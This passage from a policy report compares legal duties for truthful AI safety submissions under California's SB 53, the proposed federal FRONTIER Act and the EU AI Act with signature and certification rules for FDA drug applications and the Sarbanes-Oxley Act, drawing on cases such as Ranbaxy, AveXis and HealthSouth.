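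The verifier would also face limited consequences for a false report. The bill forbids it to knowingly make material misrepresentations, but the penalty is the loss of its licence, with no fine. It would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. This immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt an auditing firm, but it also removes one of the main reasons a private auditor has to be careful.

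The bill does not require a developer's officers to certify its safety submissions. The framework auditor would examine whether the company had appointed senior staff with enough authority to carry out its framework. The company would also register three contact people, but only to answer inquiries. If the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could order a developer to suspend or restrict a model. Anyone who wilfully violated that order or directed others to violate it, including an executive, could go to prison for up to ten years. The bill has no comparable penalty for an executive who approved a false report about the model.

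### What federal law would do to the state bans

The FRONTIER Act would probably stop California from enforcing SB 53's ban on false safety statements. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. California could argue that a duty in force since January 2026 is not "new", but the bar on enforcement suggests that the drafters also meant to cover existing laws.

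The bill would let states keep their general laws, including consumer protection laws, as long as those laws did not single out AI developers. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on state unfair competition and nuisance laws, so the state could argue that the case should be allowed to proceed. The bill could leave a temporary gap, because the federal framework duties would begin a year or more after enactment, while the limits on state law are not similarly delayed.

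In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that the federal government was still grappling with these questions, and offered California's experience as evidence for a future national policy. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

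The laws and bills differ most in which statements they cover and what the government must prove:

| Law or bill | Statements covered | Who is bound | Knowledge standard | Signature | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Any statement on catastrophic risk or its management; for large developers, also on framework compliance | All frontier developers, but only large ones face the penalty | None stated; exempts reasonable statements made in good faith | None | $1 million per violation |
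| SB 1047, early draft (never enacted) | Annual certification of compliance | Developers of the largest models, through a signing officer | Knowing falsehood, as for perjury | Chief technology officer or more senior officer | Prison for perjury |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Transparency reports | All frontier developers | Knowledge | None from the developer | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer's report after an outside assessment | Very large frontier developers | None stated | Verifier signs its own opinion | $1 million per violation per day |
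| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Answers to the Commission's requests | Companies providing the models | Intention or negligence | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Declaration of conformity | Companies providing the systems | None required, but intent affects the fine | Named person, with job title | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

### Do these bans discourage candour?

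A ban on false statements could make safety submissions less informative. A developer that describes its tests in detail and discusses its doubts gives an investigator far more statements to challenge than one that publishes a short, bland summary. SB 53 leaves room for such summaries because it lists the subjects a report must cover but, as the Assembly committee's analysis notes, sets no particular standard for the disclosures. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to cut the passages that express doubt, which are often the most useful.

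The main reply is the good-faith exception, under which a developer that reports a doubtful result, explains the doubt and gives an honest judgment should have little to fear. Admitting uncertainty even helps, because a hedged claim is easier to defend as reasonable. The exception may be less reassuring in practice, since a company might have to go through a long investigation before showing that it qualifies. It also protects only people who were reasonable as well as sincere, and experts disagree about what counts as a reasonable test for a dangerous ability.

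The good-faith exception also doesn't protect a company that admits to breaking its own rules, because it covers only statements. If a large developer admitted today to finishing its evaluations late, as Anthropic did in 2024, the statement would be true and therefore lawful, but the missed deadline could itself violate SB 53, and the company would have supplied evidence against itself. A grace period for problems that a company finds and reports would address this better than a broader exception for statements. The 60 days that the trade associations wanted would have partly addressed it, although they asked for them for other reasons.

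There is limited evidence on whether companies have become less frank. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, published after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic still acknowledged uncertainty about one of its most important judgments. Developers may not fear the ban yet, because California is not known to have imposed a penalty under it. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued instead that companies might disclose less without a legal requirement, in order to compete.

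The constitutional objection is about who decides what is false. The First Amendment strongly protects speech on public controversies, including the danger of advanced AI. Because SB 53 covers statements made anywhere, an Attorney General could in theory sue a chief executive for telling a newspaper that fears of catastrophe were overblown, if the Attorney General disagreed. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, and struck down a law against lying about military medals. But the main opinion distinguished laws against fraud, perjury and lying to officials, which punish falsehoods that cause a recognised harm.

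A ban on false test results looks much more like a law against fraud than the medals law, since customers and officials rely on the results when deciding how to use a model. The ban is most open to a First Amendment challenge where it covers opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, partly because the reports forced them to express views on contested subjects. A developer could similarly object to having to publish its judgment of catastrophic risk. California could answer that SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and requires only that it describe them honestly.

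The FRONTIER Act's rule on false statements would be easier to defend in court, because it covers only required reports and punishes only knowing falsehoods. But it would not punish a company for false statements it never checked.

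## What does a signature on a drug application do?

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and works. Most of the evidence comes from tests that the company ran or paid for, so FDA relies on the company's word, much as readers of an AI evaluation report rely on the developer's. In a 1997 article, FDA admitted that it lacked the resources to audit all the data in every application, and one of its officials described drug approval as "based on a system of trust". Several people sign for the data, and each signature covers something different.

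### From the laboratory to the application form

Suppose a company tests a new pill for high blood pressure on rats to find out whether it damages the liver. Part 58 of FDA's regulations covers laboratory and animal safety studies like this one. Dozens of people may handle the rats, the tissue samples and the statistics, but the laboratory must make one qualified person, the study director, responsible for the whole study, including the interpretation and reporting of the results. The regulation, which LegalFix's *Section 58.33* reproduces, calls this person the "single point of study control".

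The study director signs the final report. Under the rule in FindLaw's *Study director*, the director must make sure that staff followed the approved protocol (the written study plan), recorded and verified the data accurately, noted any unforeseen problem that might affect quality, and sent the raw data to an archive. The signature therefore covers both the measurements and the judgment that the pill did not harm the liver. Anyone who doubts the judgment can check the archived measurements.

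The laboratory must also have a quality assurance unit, and the study director cannot act as that unit. Its staff inspect the work, compare the final report with the raw data, and then sign a statement. According to FindLaw, the statement must give the dates of the inspections and the dates on which the unit reported its findings to management and to the study director. The staff vouch only that they inspected the work and when, not that the drug is safe. An outsider can easily check this claim, and nobody can defend a false inspection date as a difference of opinion.

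If the rats stay healthy, the company tests the drug in patients. Before running a clinical trial, a doctor must give the company a signed Form FDA 1572, according to FDA's training material. By signing, the doctor agrees to "personally conduct or supervise" the trial. This promise covers the doctor's future conduct, not the accuracy of any result. FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators* requires the doctor to keep accurate case histories, including signed consent forms, hospital charts and nurses' notes. An inspector can therefore compare a reported blood pressure with the reading a nurse wrote down.

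The company finally sends everything to FDA under Form FDA 356h, the cover form for a drug application. An official or agent of the company certifies that the data "have been reviewed" and are true and accurate "to the best of my knowledge". The form warns that a wilfully false statement is a crime under 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general federal law on false statements.

The person who signs this form may never have seen the rats or the patients. The wording does not specify who reviewed the data, so the signer can rely on colleagues. If a technician faked the liver results and no one in management knew, the signer has still certified them honestly. The study director and the doctor have much more direct knowledge of the facts, but each can vouch for only one study or one group of patients.

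Makers of medical devices sign a statement that goes further. For many devices, a company files a premarket notification, which compares the new device with one already on sale. Under FDA's *Premarket Notification Truthful And Accurate Statement*, the signer states a belief that the data are truthful and accurate and "that no material fact has been omitted". This makes the signer answerable for misleading omissions as well as false data. A 2015 version adds that the signer must be a responsible person at the company and not, for example, a consultant.

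The device statement is also limited to the best of the signer's knowledge, which matters when a company buys its tests from an outside laboratory. FDA's *Fraudulent and Unreliable Laboratory Testing Data in Premarket Submissions* acknowledged that a device company may struggle to tell whether a laboratory copied data from someone else's submission, but FDA still expected companies to notice clearly impossible results. FDA has also acted against laboratories. It found that Mid-Link, a Chinese testing company, had copied or falsified results several times. FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* states that the agency will reject every study from Mid-Link until the company deals with the problem.

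### The generic-drug scandal

FDA already required company officials to sign drug applications in the 1980s, when it discovered widespread fraud among makers of generic drugs (cheaper copies of brand-name drugs), but the signatures did not expose the fraud. Some companies suspected that FDA was favouring their rivals, but the agency would not investigate without proof. One company hired a private detective to search a target's rubbish. *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), by the pharmaceutical consultancy Lachman Consultants, credits this search with the first evidence against an FDA employee.

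A congressional subcommittee began investigating in July 1988. Dilip Shah of Quad Pharmaceuticals admitted paying about $23,000 to Charles Chang, a branch chief in FDA's generic drugs division, and smaller sums to two of the agency's chemists. One chemist received two $500 department store gift certificates, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). All three had reviewed Quad's drugs and recommended approval.

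Investigators looking for bribes also found false data. FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991) reports that by July 1991, eleven generic companies had falsified data in their applications and four FDA employees had taken illegal gifts. The people responsible were often managers whose job was to make the data reliable. Los Angeles Times' *Makers of Generic Drugs Admit Fraud* (1992) reports that Arnold Mendell, Bolar Pharmaceutical's former director of quality assurance, pleaded guilty to filing fabricated production records for an anti-convulsive drug. A Bolar executive who relied on Mendell's department before signing would have been relying on the person who filed the fabricated records.

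Drugs with false paperwork were not necessarily dangerous. Special inspections found signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws at at least seven of the top 20 generic companies. But FDA's commissioner told Congress that the 30 leading generic drugs, 76% of the market, were safe as far as the agency had looked, according to Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No 'Poison Pills'*. FDA could learn this because it could test the pills. A government that doubted an AI evaluation report could similarly test the model if it had enough staff and access to the same version.

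### Stopping the reviews

FDA responded in 1991 with what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy. If a company's wrongdoing raises a significant question about the reliability of its data, FDA normally stops scientific review of the affected applications until the company resolves the question. Because a company cannot sell a new drug without approval, each month of delay costs it sales. FDA can impose this delay without going to court or proving that any particular person lied.

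The company must then rebuild trust in its data. FDA expects it to identify everyone who may have been involved and remove them from work the agency oversees. It must also hire outside consultants to review its applications, and FDA must get their reports at the same time as the company, so that managers cannot soften the findings first.

When FDA discovers that an application contains fraudulent data, the company usually cannot fix it by substituting better data. It has to file a new application that identifies the false parts of the original, and its president, chief executive or other most responsible official should certify that the new application is truthful and accurate. For an ordinary application, a less senior official can sign.

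FDA rarely uses the policy. The *Application Integrity Policy List* named eleven companies in August 2026, several of them out of business, and the agency had last added one in October 2011. This could mean that the threat works, that fraud has become rarer or harder to detect, or that FDA prefers other tools.

### Banning people from the industry

U.S. Congress' *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992* (1992) targeted individuals by letting FDA debar them, which means banning them from working for drug companies. The House of Representatives passed it 413 to 0, and it became law in May 1992. Under the Act, FDA must permanently debar anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with the development, approval or regulation of a drug. The ban covers work "in any capacity", and a federal appeals court remarked that even working as a cook in a drug company's cafeteria would violate it.

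FDA can also debar people for up to five years for less serious offences, in some cases even if they have not been convicted themselves. For example, it can debar a senior manager who knew of a colleague's crime, or deliberately avoided finding out, and did not report it. The manager must have known that the colleague's actions were illegal, and a court must have convicted the colleague.

The Act also requires the company to include in every drug application a signed statement that no debarred person worked on it. A company that employs a debarred person can owe up to $1 million, and the person up to $250,000. FDA publishes the names of debarred people, so the statement is simple to check, unlike the accuracy of a large set of clinical data.

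Sources disagree about how many people the authorities punished over the scandal. *FDA's Faulty Safeguards Against Corruption* (2008), a report by the minority staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, gives 26 guilty pleas and convictions by the time Congress passed the Act. Lachman Consultants' *Who'da Thunk?* (2014) gives much higher, unofficial totals for the whole affair: 22 convictions of companies, 70 of industry and FDA staff, and $50 million in fines. The House staff counted 71 people debarred in the Act's first 15 years, 32 of them over the generic-drug scandal.

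In practice, debarment has been a penalty for people rather than companies. In February 2026, FDA's list of current debarments over drug applications had 150 people and no companies. House staff found in 2008 that FDA had never debarred a company, and the agency's list of expired debarments had no companies in 2024 either. The law makes companies harder to debar, since it bans them only over generic drugs, and it normally limits their bans to ten years. FDA may also hesitate to ban a company whose medicines patients need.

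Many of those people were fairly senior. Pink Sheet's *Generic drum debarments* names a former vice-president for operations at Bolar and a former vice-president for regulatory affairs and quality control at American Therapeutics. More recent cases often involve clinical trials. Lachman Consultants' *Debarments Continue* (2025) lists staff who changed laboratory results or recorded physical examinations that never took place. Debarment normally follows from a conviction, so a technician who faked data can be debarred without having signed anything, while an executive who signed the application in good faith can avoid debarment.

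Debarment can also be slow. The House staff found that, for debarments since 2000, FDA took more than 38 months on average to begin the process. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, had been in prison for almost three years before FDA moved to debar her for misconduct in the trial. The staff also listed 40 convicted people whom they thought FDA could and should have debarred. They were writing for a congressman who wanted to criticise the agency, but FDA's own published dates show some of the delays.

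### Ranbaxy

The best-known test of these rules since the 1980s is the case against Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In May 2013, its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The company agreed to pay $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the Justice Department's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). The law firm Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013) reports that Ranbaxy admitted making adulterated drugs at two Indian factories, failing to file required reports and making material false statements to FDA.

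Some of the false statements were about stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts on the shelf. A laboratory is supposed to test samples at set intervals, such as three, six and nine months. Ranbaxy tested some samples on the same day or within a few days of each other, then reported different dates. A signatory could have found this in an afternoon by comparing the reported dates with the laboratory's own records, if those records were honest.

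Much of the case against Ranbaxy came instead from a whistleblower. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, contacted FDA in 2005 and later sued the company under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf when someone has cheated it of money. A court unsealed his lawsuit on the day of the guilty plea (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*). He received more than $48 million of the settlement. FDA also inspected the factories and sent warning letters in 2006 and 2008.

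In February 2009, FDA applied the Application Integrity Policy to the factory at Paonta Sahib. It stopped reviewing any application with data from there, and Ranbaxy had to withdraw those applications or have their data checked, according to FDAnews' *Ranbaxy Compliance Issues Lead FDA to Halt Application Reviews*. A court-approved settlement in 2012 also required Ranbaxy to hire an outside expert to audit the affected applications, and to withdraw any that contained untrue statements of material fact (PharmTech, 2012). The 2009 action was FDA's most damaging measure, and it affected the company's future products four years before the guilty plea.

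Prosecutors are not known to have charged any individual at Ranbaxy. Every measure in FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, which covers 2002 to 2023, is against a company or one of its factories. Without a conviction, none of Ranbaxy's executives was subject to the rule on permanent debarment. In 2016, an arbitration tribunal in Singapore ordered the former owners to personally pay a large sum for concealing the investigations, but this was in a private dispute with Daiichi Sankyo, the Japanese company that had bought their shares. Although people signed Ranbaxy's submissions and US law allowed liars to be punished, the penalties for the false statements fell on the company.

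### AveXis

Problems with the data in a drug application can come to light after someone has signed it, as happened at AveXis, a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Novartis. AveXis developed Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease in young children, which FDA approved on 24 May 2019. On 28 June, AveXis told FDA that someone had manipulated some of the data from mouse tests in the application. Novartis had received an allegation about this in March, more than two months before the approval.

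Someone who certified the application before March could have done so honestly, but the company learned of the allegation while FDA was still deciding and did not tell the agency. Novartis explained that it had wanted to investigate first. FDA replied that it should have been told before the approval, but kept Zolgensma on the market because the manipulated data did not change its view of the trials in children.

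FDA mentioned possible civil or criminal penalties in August 2019 but closed the matter in March 2020 without imposing any. Novartis promised to tell FDA within five business days of any credible allegation about data in a pending application. That promise would have fixed the problem better than another signature on the original form. AI developers face the same problem when they discover an error or a hidden incident after publishing a system card, because an attestation made at release does not oblige anyone to correct it later.

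### What the signatures added

Rivals and a detective started the generic-drug investigation, a former executive reported Ranbaxy, and an internal allegation revealed the problem at AveXis. Inspectors and investigators then needed records to confirm what they had heard. Signatures did not uncover the false data in any of these cases, but this is weak evidence that signatures are useless, because these are the cases in which they failed. When a study director corrects a wrong number before signing, the correction does not appear in court records or newspapers. The cases also include no comparison with similar unsigned applications, so they cannot show how much fraud the signatures prevented.

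The signatures probably have the most effect when they require someone to create or check a record. The study director has to send the raw data to an archive, and the quality assurance unit has to inspect the work to have dates to report. The certification on Form 356h is backed by less of this work and mainly identifies a responsible person. The law already punished people who fabricated data or bribed officials.

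AI evaluation reports have only some of the things that make a signature on a drug application worth having:

| Support | Drug application | AI evaluation report in California |
|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Approved protocol for each study | General methods in the developer's framework |
| Raw records | Archived study data and patients' case histories | Unredacted copies of published documents, but no express duty to keep test logs |
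| Internal check | Quality assurance unit for laboratory safety studies | No required check of individual reports |
| Outside check | FDA inspections of laboratories, trial sites and factories | Outside testers whom the developer invites; state investigations |
| Whistleblowers | Possible share of the money if the government was cheated | Legal protection for certain safety staff, but no reward under SB 53 |
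| Power to block a sale | No sale without approval | No approval needed |

The last row makes the largest difference. FDA can make a company prove that its data are sound because the company needs FDA's approval. In California, a developer can release a model once it has published its transparency report, even if state officials find the report unconvincing. To copy the Application Integrity Policy, California would first have to give an agency the power to hold up a release, which would be a far bigger change than adding a signature. Debarment would be easier to copy, since a state could in principle ban a person convicted of falsifying evaluation results from preparing or signing safety submissions, even without licensing developers.

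Requiring developers to keep raw records would also add fairly little work. For an AI evaluation, these would include the exact model version, the settings, full transcripts of the model's answers, the program that graded them and a note of any runs staff discarded. Developers probably keep much of this already for their own research. But if a developer deleted the transcripts a month after publishing a system card, an investigator could not recount the results, and the person who signed for them could not show that they were right.

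## What did executive certification under Sarbanes-Oxley change?

Since August 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed on US stock markets to certify every quarterly and annual report. The Act is probably the closest model for making AI executives sign safety submissions, because in both cases a company describes itself to outsiders who cannot see its records. We also have more evidence about the effects of this certification than about the effects of signatures on drug applications, because prosecutors have tested it before a jury and researchers have measured how investors and accountants responded.

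### Why Congress wanted a signature

Enron, an energy company that had hidden large debts in outside partnerships, collapsed in December 2001. On 25 June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, so that they did not immediately reduce its profits. These costs were payments to other companies for carrying its customers' calls. Enron's former chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, told Congress that he had not known of anything improper in the accounts. WorldCom's former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, later made a similar claim at his trial.

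Executives already signed annual reports before these scandals, but they did not have to state what they had read or checked. This made it easier for a chief executive to blame the accountants.

Two days after WorldCom's admission, the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ordered the heads of the largest companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. The order covered 947 companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, according to *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law on 30 July, extended certification to all listed companies.

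### The six clauses of section 302

Section 302 of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and the finance chief each to certify six things:

1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. As far as the officer knows, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and leaves out no material fact that readers need to avoid being misled. (A fact is material, roughly, if it would matter to a reasonable investor.)
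3. As far as the officer knows, the financial statements "fairly present" the company's condition and results in all material respects.
4. The officers are responsible for the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its records accurate. They have designed these controls so that material information reaches them, evaluated them within the previous 90 days, and reported their conclusions.
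5. The officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls. They have also reported any fraud, however small, by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls.
6. The report states whether the controls have changed significantly since the officers evaluated them.

An officer who knew nothing about a fraud could honestly certify the second and third clauses. The fourth makes ignorance less useful as an excuse, because the officer also vouches for a system meant to report problems to them. If Ebbers had not known how WorldCom recorded $3.8 billion in payments, he would have needed to explain why nobody had told him.

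The fifth clause covers small frauds because a financial controller who invents a $500 invoice could invent a much larger one, and the auditors need to know about the fraud before they rely on that person's records.

Officers cannot soften the text of the certification they sign, whereas AI developers write their own assurances. A memo by the law firm Dorsey (2002) quotes the SEC's instruction that the certification's wording "may not be changed in any respect".

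FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for executives, advises officers reviewing the report to read and understand all of it and to be able to explain why they believe each statement.

### The criminal certification in section 906

Section 906 requires a second, shorter certificate and sets criminal penalties for false certification. Under the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, the same two officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the securities law on periodic reports and fairly presents the company's finances. This certificate omits the words "based on my knowledge", but an officer commits a crime only by certifying a report while knowing that it does not meet these requirements.

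Under the Act, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. An officer who does so "willfully" faces up to $5 million and 20 years.

The two offences are hard to tell apart because the second, which requires wilfulness, also requires knowledge. Wilfulness commonly means that the officer also knew that signing was unlawful. A finance chief who knew that sales were overstated but sincerely thought it was lawful to sign might therefore face only the lower penalty. Few could claim this convincingly, since the certificate itself concerns compliance with the law. An officer who carelessly signs a false report, without knowing it is false, commits neither offence.

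Section 906 also does not state a penalty for refusing to certify. Its main author, then-Senator Joseph Biden, asked the Justice Department about this gap and published the reply in the Senate record (Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*). The department believed that it could prosecute a wilful failure to certify under the general securities law, which also allows prison sentences. Without a penalty for refusing, a dishonest officer would have had less to fear from not certifying than from signing a false certificate.

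### How facts reach the signer

A chief executive cannot personally check thousands of transactions. Many companies therefore use sub-certifications, in which subordinates sign for the parts of a report they know about. The Act does not require these, but they help officers meet the fourth clause of section 302.

Suppose a company sells machinery in 20 countries. The accountant in Brazil signs a statement that the country's sales figures are complete and attaches a list of two disputed contracts. The regional finance director reviews the statement, asks about the contracts, and signs for Latin America. The group's finance chief receives a few regional statements with the unresolved problems attached. The list of problems is more useful than the signatures, because the finance chief can use it to decide where to look.

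Senior officers must still ask questions when they rely on sub-certification. In an early enforcement case, the SEC challenged a certification that relied on assurances from a 27-year-old executive vice-president, whose job included checking filings before they reached the chief executive. Lawyers took the case as a warning that a bare assurance from a colleague was not enough. Sub-certification also fails if the people providing the assurances are cooperating in a fraud.

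Section 404 supports the signature by requiring tests of the company's controls over financial reporting. Management must publish an annual assessment of these controls, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give a separate opinion on them. If either finds a material weakness, meaning a flaw that could reasonably let a material error into the accounts, the company must disclose it even if the accounts are correct.

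Investigators can compare these disclosures with the officers' certificates. According to First Reference, SEC investigators have asked whether a weakness already existed before a company corrected its accounts, and whether the section 302 process itself had weaknesses. An officer who certified in March that controls were sound, then disclosed a longstanding weakness in June, would have to explain the difference. The disclosures may also affect careers. In Computerwoche's *Good CFO, Bad CFO*, Professor Wang argues that they distinguish good finance chiefs from bad ones by revealing the quality of a company's controls.

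Under Section 304, if misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts (publish corrected ones), its chief executive and chief financial officer must return any bonuses and any profits from selling the company's shares for the 12 months after it first published the false figures.

In 2009 the SEC used section 304 against Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, without accusing him of taking part in the fraud. Schreiber, Karron and Puri (2010), in *Directors' and Officers' Liability Developments in 2009*, called this an aggressive new policy. Jenkins later agreed to return about $2.8 million. Section 304 therefore gives honest officers a financial reason to look for fraud by others, whereas section 906 punishes only officers who knowingly certify a false report.

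### Richard Scrushy's acquittal

Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face charges under the Act. Prosecutors accused him of faking the company's profits from 1996 to 2002 to raise its share price. The alleged fraud amounted to $2.7 billion and continued after the certification duty began.

Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*, and five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs testified against Scrushy. He did not testify, and his lawyers argued that the others had carried out the fraud without his knowledge. An Alabama jury acquitted him on every count in June 2005.

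Prosecutors could use the certification to show that Scrushy had vouched for the accounts, but they still had to prove that he knew they were false. They needed documents and witnesses to do that, and the main witnesses had admitted to the fraud themselves. The lead prosecutor told CNN/Money (2005) that the government had not proved that Scrushy wilfully took part in a crime, but she did not think the verdict showed anything wrong with the Act.

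Ebbers had also denied knowing about the fraud at his company, but a different jury had convicted him three months earlier under older fraud laws. Prosecutors therefore did not need a certification charge to convict an executive, and bringing one did not guarantee a conviction. Lawyers interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* partly blamed the loss on how the government had run the Scrushy case. One suggested that prosecutors drop side charges such as money laundering and concentrate on the strongest ones.

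Scrushy's acquittal also did not protect him from civil liability, which required less proof. In 2009 an Alabama judge ordered him to pay HealthSouth's shareholders about $2.9 billion.

The certification crime, section 906, produced some convictions at HealthSouth. Weston Smith, one of the five finance chiefs, had reported the fraud to the authorities and pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. Elsewhere, section 906 convictions appear to have been rare, although the Justice Department is not known to publish a count. Prosecutors can usually charge the same conduct as securities fraud or wire fraud, so they seldom need section 906.

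### How rarely the SEC uses section 302

The SEC can bring civil cases over false section 302 certifications without meeting the criminal standard of proof. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) argues that the certification rule covers negligent as well as intentional conduct, while *SOX 302 Certifications* (Carter Ledyard, 2020) says it implies strict liability. Under either reading, the SEC could pursue an officer who did not know a report was false.

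The SEC almost never brings a certification charge without another charge. *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of the Steinbergs' research, counts fewer than two dozen certification cases against chief executives and finance chiefs from 2020 to 2024. The SEC filed 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. Since the certification rule began, the SEC has apparently brought only one case solely about a knowingly false certification, and none solely about a negligent one. Carter Ledyard's review of the five years before 2020 likewise found that the SEC seldom acted unless there was fraud or a serious accounting irregularity.

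Most of the officers in these cases worked for small companies. The Steinbergs describe enforcement against the heads of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, as "nearly nonexistent". They consider this a deliberate policy of sparing senior executives and believe fairer enforcement would make reports more accurate.

Other explanations are possible. Large companies have bigger finance departments and more thorough audits, so their executives may sign fewer false reports. When the evidence of fraud is strong, a certification charge also adds little to a fraud charge, which carries heavier consequences. Although the case counts don't measure how many careless certifications the SEC chose to ignore, they show that an officer who signs carelessly, without committing fraud, has had little reason to fear a section 302 case.

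### What investors made of the certificates

Researchers first tested the effect of certification using share prices. If a sworn certificate made investors trust a company's accounts more, the company's shares should have risen when it certified. An event study measures this by using how a share normally moves with the market to estimate its expected return on the day of an event. The difference between the actual and expected returns is called the abnormal return.

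Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 companies that the SEC had ordered to certify by 14 August 2002. They found no significant price reaction for the companies that certified or for those that missed the deadline.

According to Hirtle, the companies that failed to certify were all in bankruptcy proceedings or had well-publicised accounting problems, so their failure gave investors little new information. More than 95% of the 688 companies did certify, so any one certificate also revealed little. Haslem told Yeager (2007) in *FSU researcher* that the market had already sorted the good companies from the bad. He concluded that certification "imposes cost, but there's not a lot of benefit".

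*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), a study of the same order by other researchers, instead reports positive average abnormal returns for companies whose officers certified. The conflict suggests that any effect across all large companies was small enough for the result to depend on the choice of sample and method.

Hirtle looked for an effect among banks, where investors had the most to learn because outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of loans and banks can change their holdings quickly. She studied 40 bank holding companies (companies that own banks), all of which certified on time. On the days they certified, their shares rose by an average of 0.2 to 0.3 percent, which was not statistically significant.

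The timing suggested a larger effect. The first two banks certified on 31 July, and their shares rose over 2% more than the market's overall movement would predict. Shares in banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, perhaps because investors expected them to certify too. Adding each bank's gain on 31 July to its gain on its own certification day gave a total of 85 to 100 basis points, or $85 million to $100 million for a bank worth $10 billion.

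Hirtle then checked the next 25 largest bank holding companies, which the order did not cover. Their shares did not rise significantly on the same days, so general good news about banking is an unlikely explanation. The gains were also larger at banks that were harder to assess, such as those with split credit ratings. These comparisons make the evidence stronger than an average gain alone, but the evidence comes from 40 companies over two weeks, and much of the total gain depends on one day and two early certifiers.

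Share prices also measure only what investors believed. Investors might have trusted a certification that had not changed the accounts, or ignored one that had led a chief financial officer to correct a serious error.

### Did the accounts themselves change?

Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, compared company accounts from before and after the Act. They looked first at discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on managers' estimates. For example, a company must estimate how many customers will never pay their bills, and a low estimate raises this year's profit.

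Discretionary accruals fell after the Act. Companies also began to report losses more quickly than gains, which accountants call conservative reporting. For instance, a company that expected to lose a lawsuit and win a large contract would record the probable loss immediately but record no profit from the contract until it had won it.

Other researchers have criticised the usual measure of conservatism because it can show a change where there was none. Harakeh, Lee and Walker (2017), in *Understanding how the effects of conditional conservatism measurement bias vary*, therefore repeated this part of the study with a second measure less prone to this problem. They used data from 2000 to 2004, with 5,622 annual company observations on each side of the change. Their measure compares how widely earnings vary after bad news and after good news. The ratio rose from 1.16 to 1.34, so the increase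 in caution was probably real.

More cautious accounts are not necessarily more accurate. Zhou (2008), in *Financial reporting after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, points out that conservative reporting can be a way to manipulate earnings. A manager could exaggerate this year's losses to make next year's profits look better. An AI executive who had to sign might similarly prefer to overstate a model's dangers, since regulators rarely punish a company for sounding too worried. That would reduce false reassurance but make it harder for readers to tell which models are truly dangerous.

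### Separating the signature from everything else

Lobo and Zhou attribute the change to the Act and the certification requirement together. Their study cannot separate the two effects, because listed companies came under both at almost the same time. A better test would compare companies that differed only in whether their executives had to certify.

The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and limited the other work they could sell to their clients. The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, gave the remaining firms a strong reason to challenge doubtful accounts. The section 404 reports are a less likely cause of the early changes because large companies began publishing them only in late 2004, although companies had started preparing well before then.

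Prosecutors were more active too. The president set up a Corporate Fraud Task Force in July 2002, and it marked its fifth anniversary with a tally of convicted executives (CFO, 2007). The Congressional Research Service noted that many observers considered such prosecutions crucial to restoring investors' confidence. A finance chief who became more careful in 2003 might have been responding to the certification requirement or to news of Scrushy's former colleagues pleading guilty.

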